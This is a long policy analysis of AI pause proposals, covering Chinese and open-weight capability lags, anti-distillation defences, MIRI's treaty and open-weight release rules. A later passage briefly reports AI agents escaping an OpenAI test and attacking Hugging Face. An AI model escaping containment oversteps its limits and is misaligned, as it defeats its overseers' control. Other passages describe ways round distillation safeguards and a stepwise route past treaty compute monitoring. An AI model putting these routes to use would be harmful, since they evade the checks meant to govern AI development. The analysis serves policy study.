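Published estimates of L range from three to ten months. Most measure what scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, determines the length of a pause. This gap has to be forecast, and it is longer than the backward-looking gap if the follower slows down.

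Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on cyber tasks only, in a study that NDTV reported. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on published test questions with results on secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

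| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | 3 |
| Epoch AI, models to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 |
| Ihle, June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
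| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, task length | 4.4 |

Much of the spread comes from differences between the tests. Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to, which would explain why their models do worse on unpublished questions. Epoch warns that distilled models are especially prone to this. DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in CAISI's private tests it was closer to the older GPT-5. Private test results are probably the better guide to what a model could do in a real attack or research project, so seven months may well underestimate the lag.

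The estimated lag also depends on which dates are compared. Epoch uses public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while some evidence suggests that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3, the first American model above that score, had come out in April, so Qwen3 was about three months behind. But OpenAI had presented an early version of o3 in December 2024, and counting from then gives seven months. To account for these differences in release timing, ChinaTalk adds two months to the average lag.

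The lag in months can also understate the gap in ability, because new models arrive in jumps. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail by four months, which corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. When a closed model jumps well past a given score, the lag for that score is counted from the jump, even though the model is already well ahead of that score.

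Researchers disagree about whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing. AISI found it narrowing in cyber skills, and Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy. CAISI found the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it roughly constant. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on the LiveBench benchmark at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That percentage, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4, is a poor measure of how far behind in time a model is, because the best models' scores bunch together as a test gets easier for them.

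### Signs of a slowdown in late 2026

By late November most reports said the gap was widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that it could grow from between three and six months to nine. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Mozilla's September report had put the best open-weight model just three points behind the closed leader. The gap in scores grew partly because of new American models and partly because the index changed. It now includes tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up.

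The first direct evidence on s came the same month. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation and said new American limits on rented computing power could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, s would be 0.5 or less, assuming each release brings the same improvement as before.

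These accounts come from unnamed people, and the companies may have reasons to exaggerate or play down their difficulties. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said publicly that its model training would slow and updates would come later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that defences against distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, while the loss of rented chips mainly affects the big training runs behind new flagships.

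The delays show that Chinese developers depended on American inputs, which supports the main premise of the drafting argument. But American companies kept releasing better models throughout the autumn while they and their government cut off access to outputs and chips. This evidence therefore leaves open how much the followers would slow down if the leaders did too, and the inputs remained available but stopped improving.

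### Whether the defences will hold

OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, showing customers at most a summary, and use software to flag suspicious patterns of requests. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses as suspected distillation. It says early evidence suggests these measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

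Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through proxies abroad, and some sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

Coding ability is especially hard to protect. When Claude writes software, it edits files and runs tests on the user's own machine, so the user sees every action even if the reasoning stays hidden. A follower can record those actions, check the finished code by running it, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. Chinese companies have already concentrated on coding. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure and focused on agentic coding,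 in which a model writes and tests software by itself. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, targeted software engineering and long tasks.

Outside developers may be closer to the frontier in coding than indexes of general ability suggest. This would weaken the argument that dependence on the leaders keeps them behind, because coding is the ability that most worries advocates of a pause. A model that writes software well can help build its successor, and it can write programs that break into other people's systems.

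The defences also work only if every leading company adopts them. As it became harder to obtain data from Anthropic and OpenAI, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, according to The Business Times' sources. Likewise, if only two or three American companies paused by private agreement, followers could learn from whichever strong model was still improving, and s would hardly fall.

Blocking distillation would also affect Chinese companies unequally. Interconnected argues that independent laboratories distil because they are desperate for good data, while laboratories inside big technology companies can use data from their other businesses. The article came out before Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation, so the difference may be smaller than it seemed. Still, a company with its own users and chips would probably slow down less.

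### Could followers start to lead?

If frontier developers paused, Chinese developers might do more of the work themselves. Beren sees no fundamental obstacle to this. China has many experts who could write training data, and he suspects that its laboratories prefer distillation mostly because it is cheaper and easier than managing people. On chips, Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. On this view, losing American inputs would slow China for a year or two and then leave it less dependent than before.

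Laboratories close to the frontier could also find it easier to jump ahead with an original idea. Epoch accepts this and notes that scarcity pushes smaller laboratories towards efficient methods and risky experiments. DeepSeek has produced important innovations. But Epoch doubts that laboratories with a tenth of their rivals' computing power will innovate faster, since laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments and richer companies can also pay more for talent. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important ideas, including the reasoning models that others then copied. Epoch does not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough, though, and a long pause would give outsiders more time to find one while preventing participants from using their own.

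The cycling comparison leaves out published weights, which let followers learn from each other as well as from the leaders. Once one follower publishes a model at the paused level, the others can distil from it with its full reasoning visible and no company watching for suspicious requests. The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI have built would then protect only capabilities that the open model lacks. If an outsider went beyond the paused level and published the result, that would help the rest advance too.

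### A lead that never feels large enough

Even if ChinaTalk's numbers are right, they may not persuade the people who would have to approve a slowdown. Qian argues that the demand for a larger lead comes less from measurements of AI models than from other beliefs about China, such as those about its talent, electricity and data. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though people point to prominent researchers who have moved back. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of the electricity China consumes, and power cannot replace missing chips. China's supposed advantage in data does not help much either, because both countries train their models on largely the same internet, and Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content.

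She concludes that the worry is more psychological than technical, and that people will keep using "get ahead first" as an argument against regulation unless the anxiety behind it is addressed. People in Washington told her they wanted stricter chip controls and anti-distillation measures. These do seem to be widening the lead, but she thinks a wider lead alone will not reassure them.

Open-weight releases probably add to the worry, because the best Chinese models are public while American models two months ahead of them are still unreleased. Officials and investors who judge by the models they can see will tend to think China is closer than it is.

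## The view that a pause must also cover the release of weights

A pause cannot recall a strong model once an outside developer has published its weights, so several proposals try to keep dangerous weights from becoming public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, would stop anyone from training such models. Amodei would require safety tests before release. Two researchers writing in The Wire China want the United States and China to start with an understanding on open-weight models alone.

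### MIRI's limit on training

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a complete treaty text with commentary. Under the proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

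Treaty members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report the run in advance, open its code and data to review, and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. It could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a purpose, would count as training. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.

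Training several current open-weight models again would break the ban. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, very probably took far more. Scher and colleagues chose the lower number because they expect no model below it to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They call all their thresholds guesses that need more study.

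Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The team calculates that they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so their owner could fine-tune a model unobserved but would struggle to train a banned one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) rates one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, which leaves nearly all households below the limit.

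The coalition would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. Their companies could still rent chips in member states, under monitoring, though the team notes that members could forbid this too. If an outsider began working towards superintelligence, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. In a later reply to critics, MIRI's team argued that the agreement can work without every country if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to the cloud.

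China would be a founding member, so the treaty would bind Moonshot, DeepSeek and the other companies that now publish the strongest open weights. The team estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. With China in the treaty, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

If the plan works as intended, it needs no rule on publication, because a developer cannot publish a model that nobody has trained. This holds only if the cap is low enough that every permitted model is harmless and the treaty takes effect before anyone has trained a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues want to stop early for this reason. They point out that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

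### What the draft leaves out

None of the fifteen articles governs the publication of weights. The coalition's technical body could demand a copy of a model from a monitored run, test it, and order a pause during training if it found worrying abilities. But after training, it could use its tests only to judge whether the thresholds need to change. The text gives it no power to forbid the developer from publishing the finished model.

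The commentary also covers models that are already public. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop large modifications, which is the purpose of the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training. That limit is about a fortieth of the compute Epoch estimates DeepSeek used to train R1.

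This leaves a gap for strong models that exist but are still private. If the treaty took effect tomorrow, Anthropic and OpenAI could not train successors to their best models, but nothing in the text would stop them from publishing the ones they have. A rule would be feasible here because the companies still hold the only authorised copies. The treaty would also give them a new reason to publish, since a company that can no longer improve its product might give it away to keep customers from moving to free rivals, or sell the weights when it runs out of money. A government could argue that such a release breaks the general promise in Article I not to permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI", but the more specific duties in other articles concern training, chips and research.

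The treaty restricts publishing only for research. Members may not assist or share prohibited research, such as methods that greatly cut the computation needed for a strong general model, and the treaty lists publishing among the forbidden ways to share it. So the treaty would cover the technical report released with a new open-weight model more clearly than the weights themselves.

Open weights appear by name in an appendix of steps that governments could take today, one of which is for the United States to work with China on standards for open-weight models and their evaluation, limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their omission elsewhere is therefore probably a choice about priorities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later paper on how to check compliance with such a treaty, covers weights. Anyone who wanted AI systems to do forbidden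 research would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. The paper suggests limiting access to the weights through better security at AI companies, regulation and international norms on releases, and companies' own non-proliferation policies. Once the weights of such a model are public, preventing the research depends entirely on monitoring chips.

### When controls must reach inference

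Under the MIRI draft, running existing AI models (inference) would stay legal, and inspectors would only need to confirm that a data centre was not training. This is easier because training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a coalition could fit slow cables that permit inference and rule out large training runs.

Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. They say the same of a model that can do a substantial part of AI development itself, since it could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware.

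*The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper that builds on the MIRI draft, describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or they could verify that chips run only approved, harmless models. Both would require governments to monitor even small clusters that could run the dangerous model.

The size of the cluster needed to run a model depends on the model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. K3 takes up about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and 1,400 at half a byte, so anyone who wanted to run it entirely in fast memory would need a cluster that the treaty already covers. This is a coincidence, since the team chose the limit with training in mind, and smaller models could escape it. A model with one trillion parameters would fit on sixteen H100s at one byte per parameter, and owners of smaller machines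 can keep part of a model in ordinary memory and accept slow answers. If a developer published a catastrophically dangerous one-trillion-parameter model, governments would have to find clusters well below the limit. Scher and colleagues already expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate.

Publishing a model's weights makes the warning more urgent, because governments would then have to watch every machine that can run the model instead of inspecting one company. In August 2025 the MIRI team could assume that existing models were too weak to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. *The Closing Window* still treats existing systems as safe enough to run freely, but that assumption is less secure than the MIRI team's was. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and by AISI's measurements open-weight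 models trail closed ones in cyber skills by only four to seven months.

### Testing before release

In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" for cyber, biological and alignment risks before developers release them. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt under the industry proposals that he welcomed. The testing would apply regardless of a model's country of origin.

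This rule would permit much that the MIRI treaty forbids. A company could train a model of any size and publish the weights if the tests went well. Amodei thinks testing, not a judgment made in advance, should decide whether publishing weights is too dangerous. Supporters of open weights claimed in a public letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei considers the opposite at least as likely, with biology as his main example, and wants evidence on each model.

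The statement leaves open what would happen to a model that failed, although he later proposed, in November, that regulators be able to block deployment. It also sets no pass mark. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think-tank Centre for Future Generations, comes closer to one. It would let a developer open a model only when there is credible evidence that people can effectively mitigate its risks, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A model with inconclusive test results, which might be released under a bare testing requirement, would stay closed or go to a restricted group of users.

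Proponents of this view also argue that voluntary testing falls short because developers have no common standard for when to publish weights. One company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes an equally capable one. Meta released a new series of open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Licence terms offer little protection once weights are published. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

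Amodei says, for the same reason, that testing would have to be global to be effective and that "even the CCP would need to be on board". That condition is demanding, even if China shares his wish to keep AI away from biological weapons. If only American companies had to test, the strongest open-weight models would still reach American users from abroad without testing.

Governments would also have to pay for testers. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the US government's main centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million at Britain's AISI. The American budget comes to about a quarter of a million dollars for each of the 59 notable models that American developers released last year. China has broad legal powers over its companies, and its internet regulator recently required security testing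 and protection against loss of control. But the country divides oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised body with a mandate like the American centre's. A worldwide testing rule would need either such a body in China or testers from elsewhere whom Beijing trusts.

### A separate understanding between the United States and China

In June 2026, Kristy Loke, who researches China's AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, argued in The Wire China that open-weight models should be treated as a separate subject. They propose starting without a treaty, with regular meetings where experts from both countries, advised by the leading developers, would share concerns and good practice. If that went well, the two governments could agree on shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and later perhaps on red lines that would also apply to closed models.

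Their main argument is that the United States and China, which trust each other very little, could check each other's compliance with a pause on releasing weights. A treaty on training needs inspectors in data centres, because nobody outside can see what a chip is computing. Published weights are open to everyone, so a researcher in Beijing can test an American model, and one in Washington a Chinese model, without asking permission.

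Loke and Casper also think the two governments want similar things. The Trump administration's AI plan endorses open models as a source of innovation, and China has made them part of its industrial strategy. A disaster traced to an open-weight model would turn the public in both countries against such models. Both governments have begun to look at the risks. Last year China's internet regulator urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think-tank close to the government tested 15 leading Chinese coding models for misuse and other risks. The American centre has tested DeepSeek's models.

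Loke and Casper accept that this would be difficult. Chinese officials value open weights partly because they weaken American chip controls, and American officials worry about losing influence over the software other countries build on. Either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other, for instance by writing one that only the other side's models fail.

Checking published weights shows whether a company has broken the standard, but only after people have downloaded the model. The evidence can support penalties and make another violation less likely, but the copies already in circulation remain. To prevent a dangerous release, the two governments would need tests before publication. The problem of trust would then return, because Americans would have to believe a Chinese laboratory's account of its tests or find a way to take part in them.

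The official dialogue has moved towards this question but has not settled it. The Straits Times reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange testing practices. That is the first step on Loke and Casper's list, and it commits neither side to withhold anything. Shortly after the November summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

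### One model, three designs

An example shows how the designs differ. A company in a country outside every agreement owns 1,000 H100s. It trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below MIRI's cap, and publishes the weights. The training takes a little over nine days on the team's assumptions. A second group downloads the model and uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train it to break into computer systems. A third group trains that version further with another 5 × 10^22 FLOP. A fourth writes software that lets many copies of the model work together, which involves no training. The final system is far better at attacks than the published model.

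None of these steps is large enough to be banned under the MIRI treaty. If the second and third groups worked in member states, they would have to report their runs, because both are above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors could refuse to allow them. But 16 H100s, the largest cluster a group may keep undeclared, could finish each run in about 37 days, so groups willing to break the rule might escape notice. In a country outside the coalition, they would have no duty to report. Members could act against the original company only through its hardware, since they claim the right to deny unsupervised chips to outsiders. They would have to find the cluster and act within days.

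It is also unclear whether the treaty's cap applies to the steps combined. The articles cap each training run, while the commentary refers to the total operations used to train an AI. The total in the example is 9 × 10^23, still under the cap. Two more groups of the same size would bring it to 10^24, and a third would take it over, but each run would still be legal under the wording of the articles. Regulators could adopt a cumulative count, but they would need to know the history of every copy of a published model, and its users have no reason to keep records.

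A testing rule would catch the original model only if the company's government applied the rule, the model were capable enough to need testing, and the testers asked what others could make of it. The last condition matters most, because testers who try the model only as the company intends to publish it will find modest skills and allow its release. They could instead fine-tune it for attacks themselves, with as much computing power as a criminal group might have, and judge the result. Testers would probably foresee the second and third steps this way, but they are less likely to foresee the fourth, since people may invent new ways of using a model years after its release. Anyone who published an improved version would also have to submit it for testing, but the rule would not cover a group that kept its version private.

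A bilateral understanding would not cover the example unless the company were American or Chinese. Even then, coverage would depend on whether the shared standard applied to modified models. Researchers could at least examine each published improvement, which the MIRI treaty does not provide for, but they too would not see private versions.

Testing that includes hostile fine-tuning therefore comes closest to catching the chain, because it can catch the first link. None of the designs catches a private version that someone builds in small steps on a small cluster. Scher and colleagues could reply that this doesn't matter, because a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP is harmless whatever people do to it. That may be true with the algorithms of 2025.

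### Whether a training cap is enough

Anyone who trusts the cap has a good objection to a separate rule on releases. If every legal model is harmless, the rule prevents no danger and has large drawbacks. Amodei himself calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". They are free to download, and researchers and small businesses depend on them. The rule would also add its own tests, inspectors and penalties to an already ambitious treaty.

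The reply starts from the fact that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. The MIRI draft uses an estimate from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues that this amount falls by a factor of about three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that needs exactly 10^24 FLOP on the day a treaty begins.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
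|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

After a little over four years, anyone could train that model without telling the authorities, because training it would take less than 10^22 FLOP. The strongest legal model would also keep improving. After three years, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train at the start of the pause, about nine times as much as DeepSeek-V3 took.

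The estimate is uncertain and may be out of date. Ho and colleagues published it in March 2024, months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so it cannot reflect what developers have since gained from large-scale reinforcement learning. Firm evidence from later years is hard to find. Moonshot claims that K3 is 250 percent more efficient than before, which would be a 3.5-fold gain, but this is a company's claim about its own product. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving by itself, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues fear such jumps most, because they could undermine the treaty with little warning.

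To address this problem, they would restrict research and lower the thresholds as needed. If the restrictions halved the rate of progress, so that a threefold gain took two years, the model in the table would stay above the monitored level for more than eight years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds limits that do not depend on FLOP. Under an agreement, training data might contain at most 5 percent code, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. If developers observed these limits, few legal models would be worth worrying about.

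A lower threshold, though, works only on models that nobody has trained yet. Suppose a company legally publishes a model in the second year, and in the third the coalition discovers that a new training method makes models of that size dangerous. The coalition can forbid new models of that size, but it cannot withdraw the published one, which people can now improve with the same method at a small fraction of the original cost. Scher and colleagues recognise a similar problem when they ask the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that could make an old model perform much better. The developer of a private model can respond to such a discovery by restricting access.

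Algorithmic progress also limits the value of a release rule. If it goes on long enough, people will be able to train a dangerous model from scratch on hardware they already own, and withholding weights will achieve little. The rule matters most before then, while training the model still takes a well-equipped company but modifying it takes only a small group. How long this period lasts depends on the rate of progress and on how well the research ban works, and nobody has good evidence on how well the ban works.

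The case for a release rule is much stronger under restraints milder than MIRI's. Under the pacing that Amodei proposes, companies would keep training models beyond today's frontier, but more slowly. The proposal allows for some of these models to be dangerous, since the extra time is meant for learning how to handle them, so the cap's assurance that every legal model is harmless would not hold from the start. A rule that limited only the speed of training would let a participant publish a dangerous model, which would undo the delay for everyone.

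## The view that open releases are not the danger

Many people in the AI industry think a rule against publishing weights would do more harm than the releases. They argue that open weights help defenders and keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Some people who want frontier development to stop also see no need to restrict publication.

### The industry letter of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, and the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. About 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded on 24 July by signing Microsoft's open letter to Washington, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August,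 but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories argued against a ban and did not mention a pause. The AI employees' letter on pacing came out four days later. Willison (2026) records in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI signed the first letter and its chief scientist signed the second. The two positions are compatible, since a government could slow the training of new models and still let companies publish the ones they have.

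The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition because startups, universities and public institutions can build on a published model without paying to train one, and customers can change suppliers without losing what they have built. Cybernews reported in *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90 percent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. Amodei accepts most of this part of the letter, although he says open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

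The signatories also claim that openness helps people develop safeguards. A researcher with the weights can examine a model's inner workings and retrain it to see how its safeguards fail, while a customer of a closed model sees little more than its answers. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

This is a good reason to publish some models, but perhaps not the strongest ones. *Position* (2025), an academic paper, proposes that frontier laboratories release, after a delay, "analog" versions of their models capped at a small fraction of the original's size. It collects evidence that what researchers learn from small models carries over to large ones. If that is right, outside researchers could do much of their work during a pause without the weights of the best models. They would still miss any dangerous behaviour that appears only at full size.

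The letter compares open models to open-source software, where many people can find and repair a flaw. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, made the same point to Cybernews, saying that visible weaknesses can also be fixed. But people install software patches to protect themselves. If a model's flaw is that it will help a user break into a bank, a criminal has no reason to install the corrected version and can keep the old one.

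The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but released weights cannot be recalled, so waiting for a harm to be demonstrated may mean acting too late. The letter also gives no test for deciding which weights are safe to publish, as an opinion writer complained in Hindustan Times' *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model under any circumstances and deal with catastrophic risks.

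Both sides have money at stake. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold. Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Signing the letter did not commit OpenAI and Google to publishing their best models, so they gave up little.

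### Control by a few companies or governments

The concentration-of-power argument is that whoever controls the only strong models can decide what everyone else may do with them. That could be a company that refuses some customers or raises its prices, or it could be a government. The letter that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and the process that cleared GPT-5.6 were both private. The opinion writer in Hindustan Times calls this a licensing regime "with no statute, published standard or appeal process", although he thinks Trump handled Fable appropriately given the information Trump had. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that restricting open models could help governments interfere with people's access to information.

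A pause could increase this danger. If nobody may train beyond the frontier, the companies already there keep their lead for as long as the agreement lasts, and governments gain a reason to supervise them closely. Open models would then be the main check on both. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including Sacks warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models.

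Countries without frontier developers have the most to lose from a rule restricting open releases. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data.

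China has made this need part of its diplomacy. In July, 29 countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, founded a Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation. Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and warned against "new historical injustices" in access. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that this put Xi and Nvidia's chief executive on the same side of the argument. If participants in a pause also forbade strong open releases, they would give China an opening with countries they might want to bring into the pause.

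Still, Krikorian's examples are probably far below the frontier, so a rule that covered only the strongest models would not apply to them. The argument is harder to answer for cyber defence. A country whose banks face attacks by strong models needs strong models to defend them, and if all such models are closed, it must ask a foreign company for access.

Downloaded models bring some dependence too. A country can keep running K3 if Moonshot stops publishing, but it will not get better models from the company. It also has to trust the developer. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. The memo says there is no public evidence that China has planted a backdoor in a model,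 but that users cannot check how a Chinese developer trained its models.

### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best example for people who think open models help defence. About 95 percent of the agents that escaped OpenAI's test ran on an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, so nobody outside the company could have downloaded it. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model run on their own servers. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 25 companies that month to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

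The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can refuse them, but not that the model has to be open to everyone. Closed providers could approve hospitals, banks and security teams in advance, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. This would not help anyone still unapproved when an attack came, and smaller organisations would probably wait longest. OpenAI could also shut down its own agents because it controlled the machines they ran on, whereas nobody could do that to a swarm running on downloaded weights.

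People also gain unauthorised access to closed models. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that this happened to Mythos even during its most limited private test. He thinks such failures spread dangerous capabilities much faster than criminals could by adapting an open model with a trillion parameters, which is difficult. He says closed services should in principle be safer, but their providers have yet to demonstrate it. However, a provider that discovers a leak can close the account and repair the weakness, so the safety advantage of a closed model depends on how often its provider does so in time.

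Whether broad access favours defence depends on how quickly defenders can find and repair weaknesses, and on whether they try to. Software is a fairly hopeful case. When security agencies warned of major flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70 percent of websites, its developers quickly released a patch, although several government sites went offline for a time. But the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* quotes one of its fellows, Dario Marino, warning that the companies most at risk of attack also underinvest in defence. These companies may never use a published model to protect themselves, while criminals have a strong incentive to use it. Security experts told CyberScoop that widely available AI tools benefit low-level criminals most, because they previously lacked the skill or money for serious attacks.

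The outlook is much less hopeful in biology because, as Amodei argues, defences take years to build. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. A published model could help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but it would do much less to speed up manufacturing and clinical trials.

These differences make the letter's general claim hard to accept, and they count against a general claim that openness favours attackers too. A model that is excellent at repairing code and useless for making viruses might help defenders more than attackers. The opinion writer in Hindustan Times wants the United States to build the world's best open model and remove its dangerous capabilities before release. Anthropic and AE Studio have also studied training models in modules, which Amodei considers promising for making open weights safer. These ideas would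 settle much of the dispute if users could not restore the missing abilities.

### A duty to publish as a brake on the frontier

On the day Amodei called for pacing, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asked him to support a different law. It would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offered to the public, so Anthropic would have to publish Fable's weights on the day it released the model. Internal and research models would be exempt, and governments could still get access to unreleased models.

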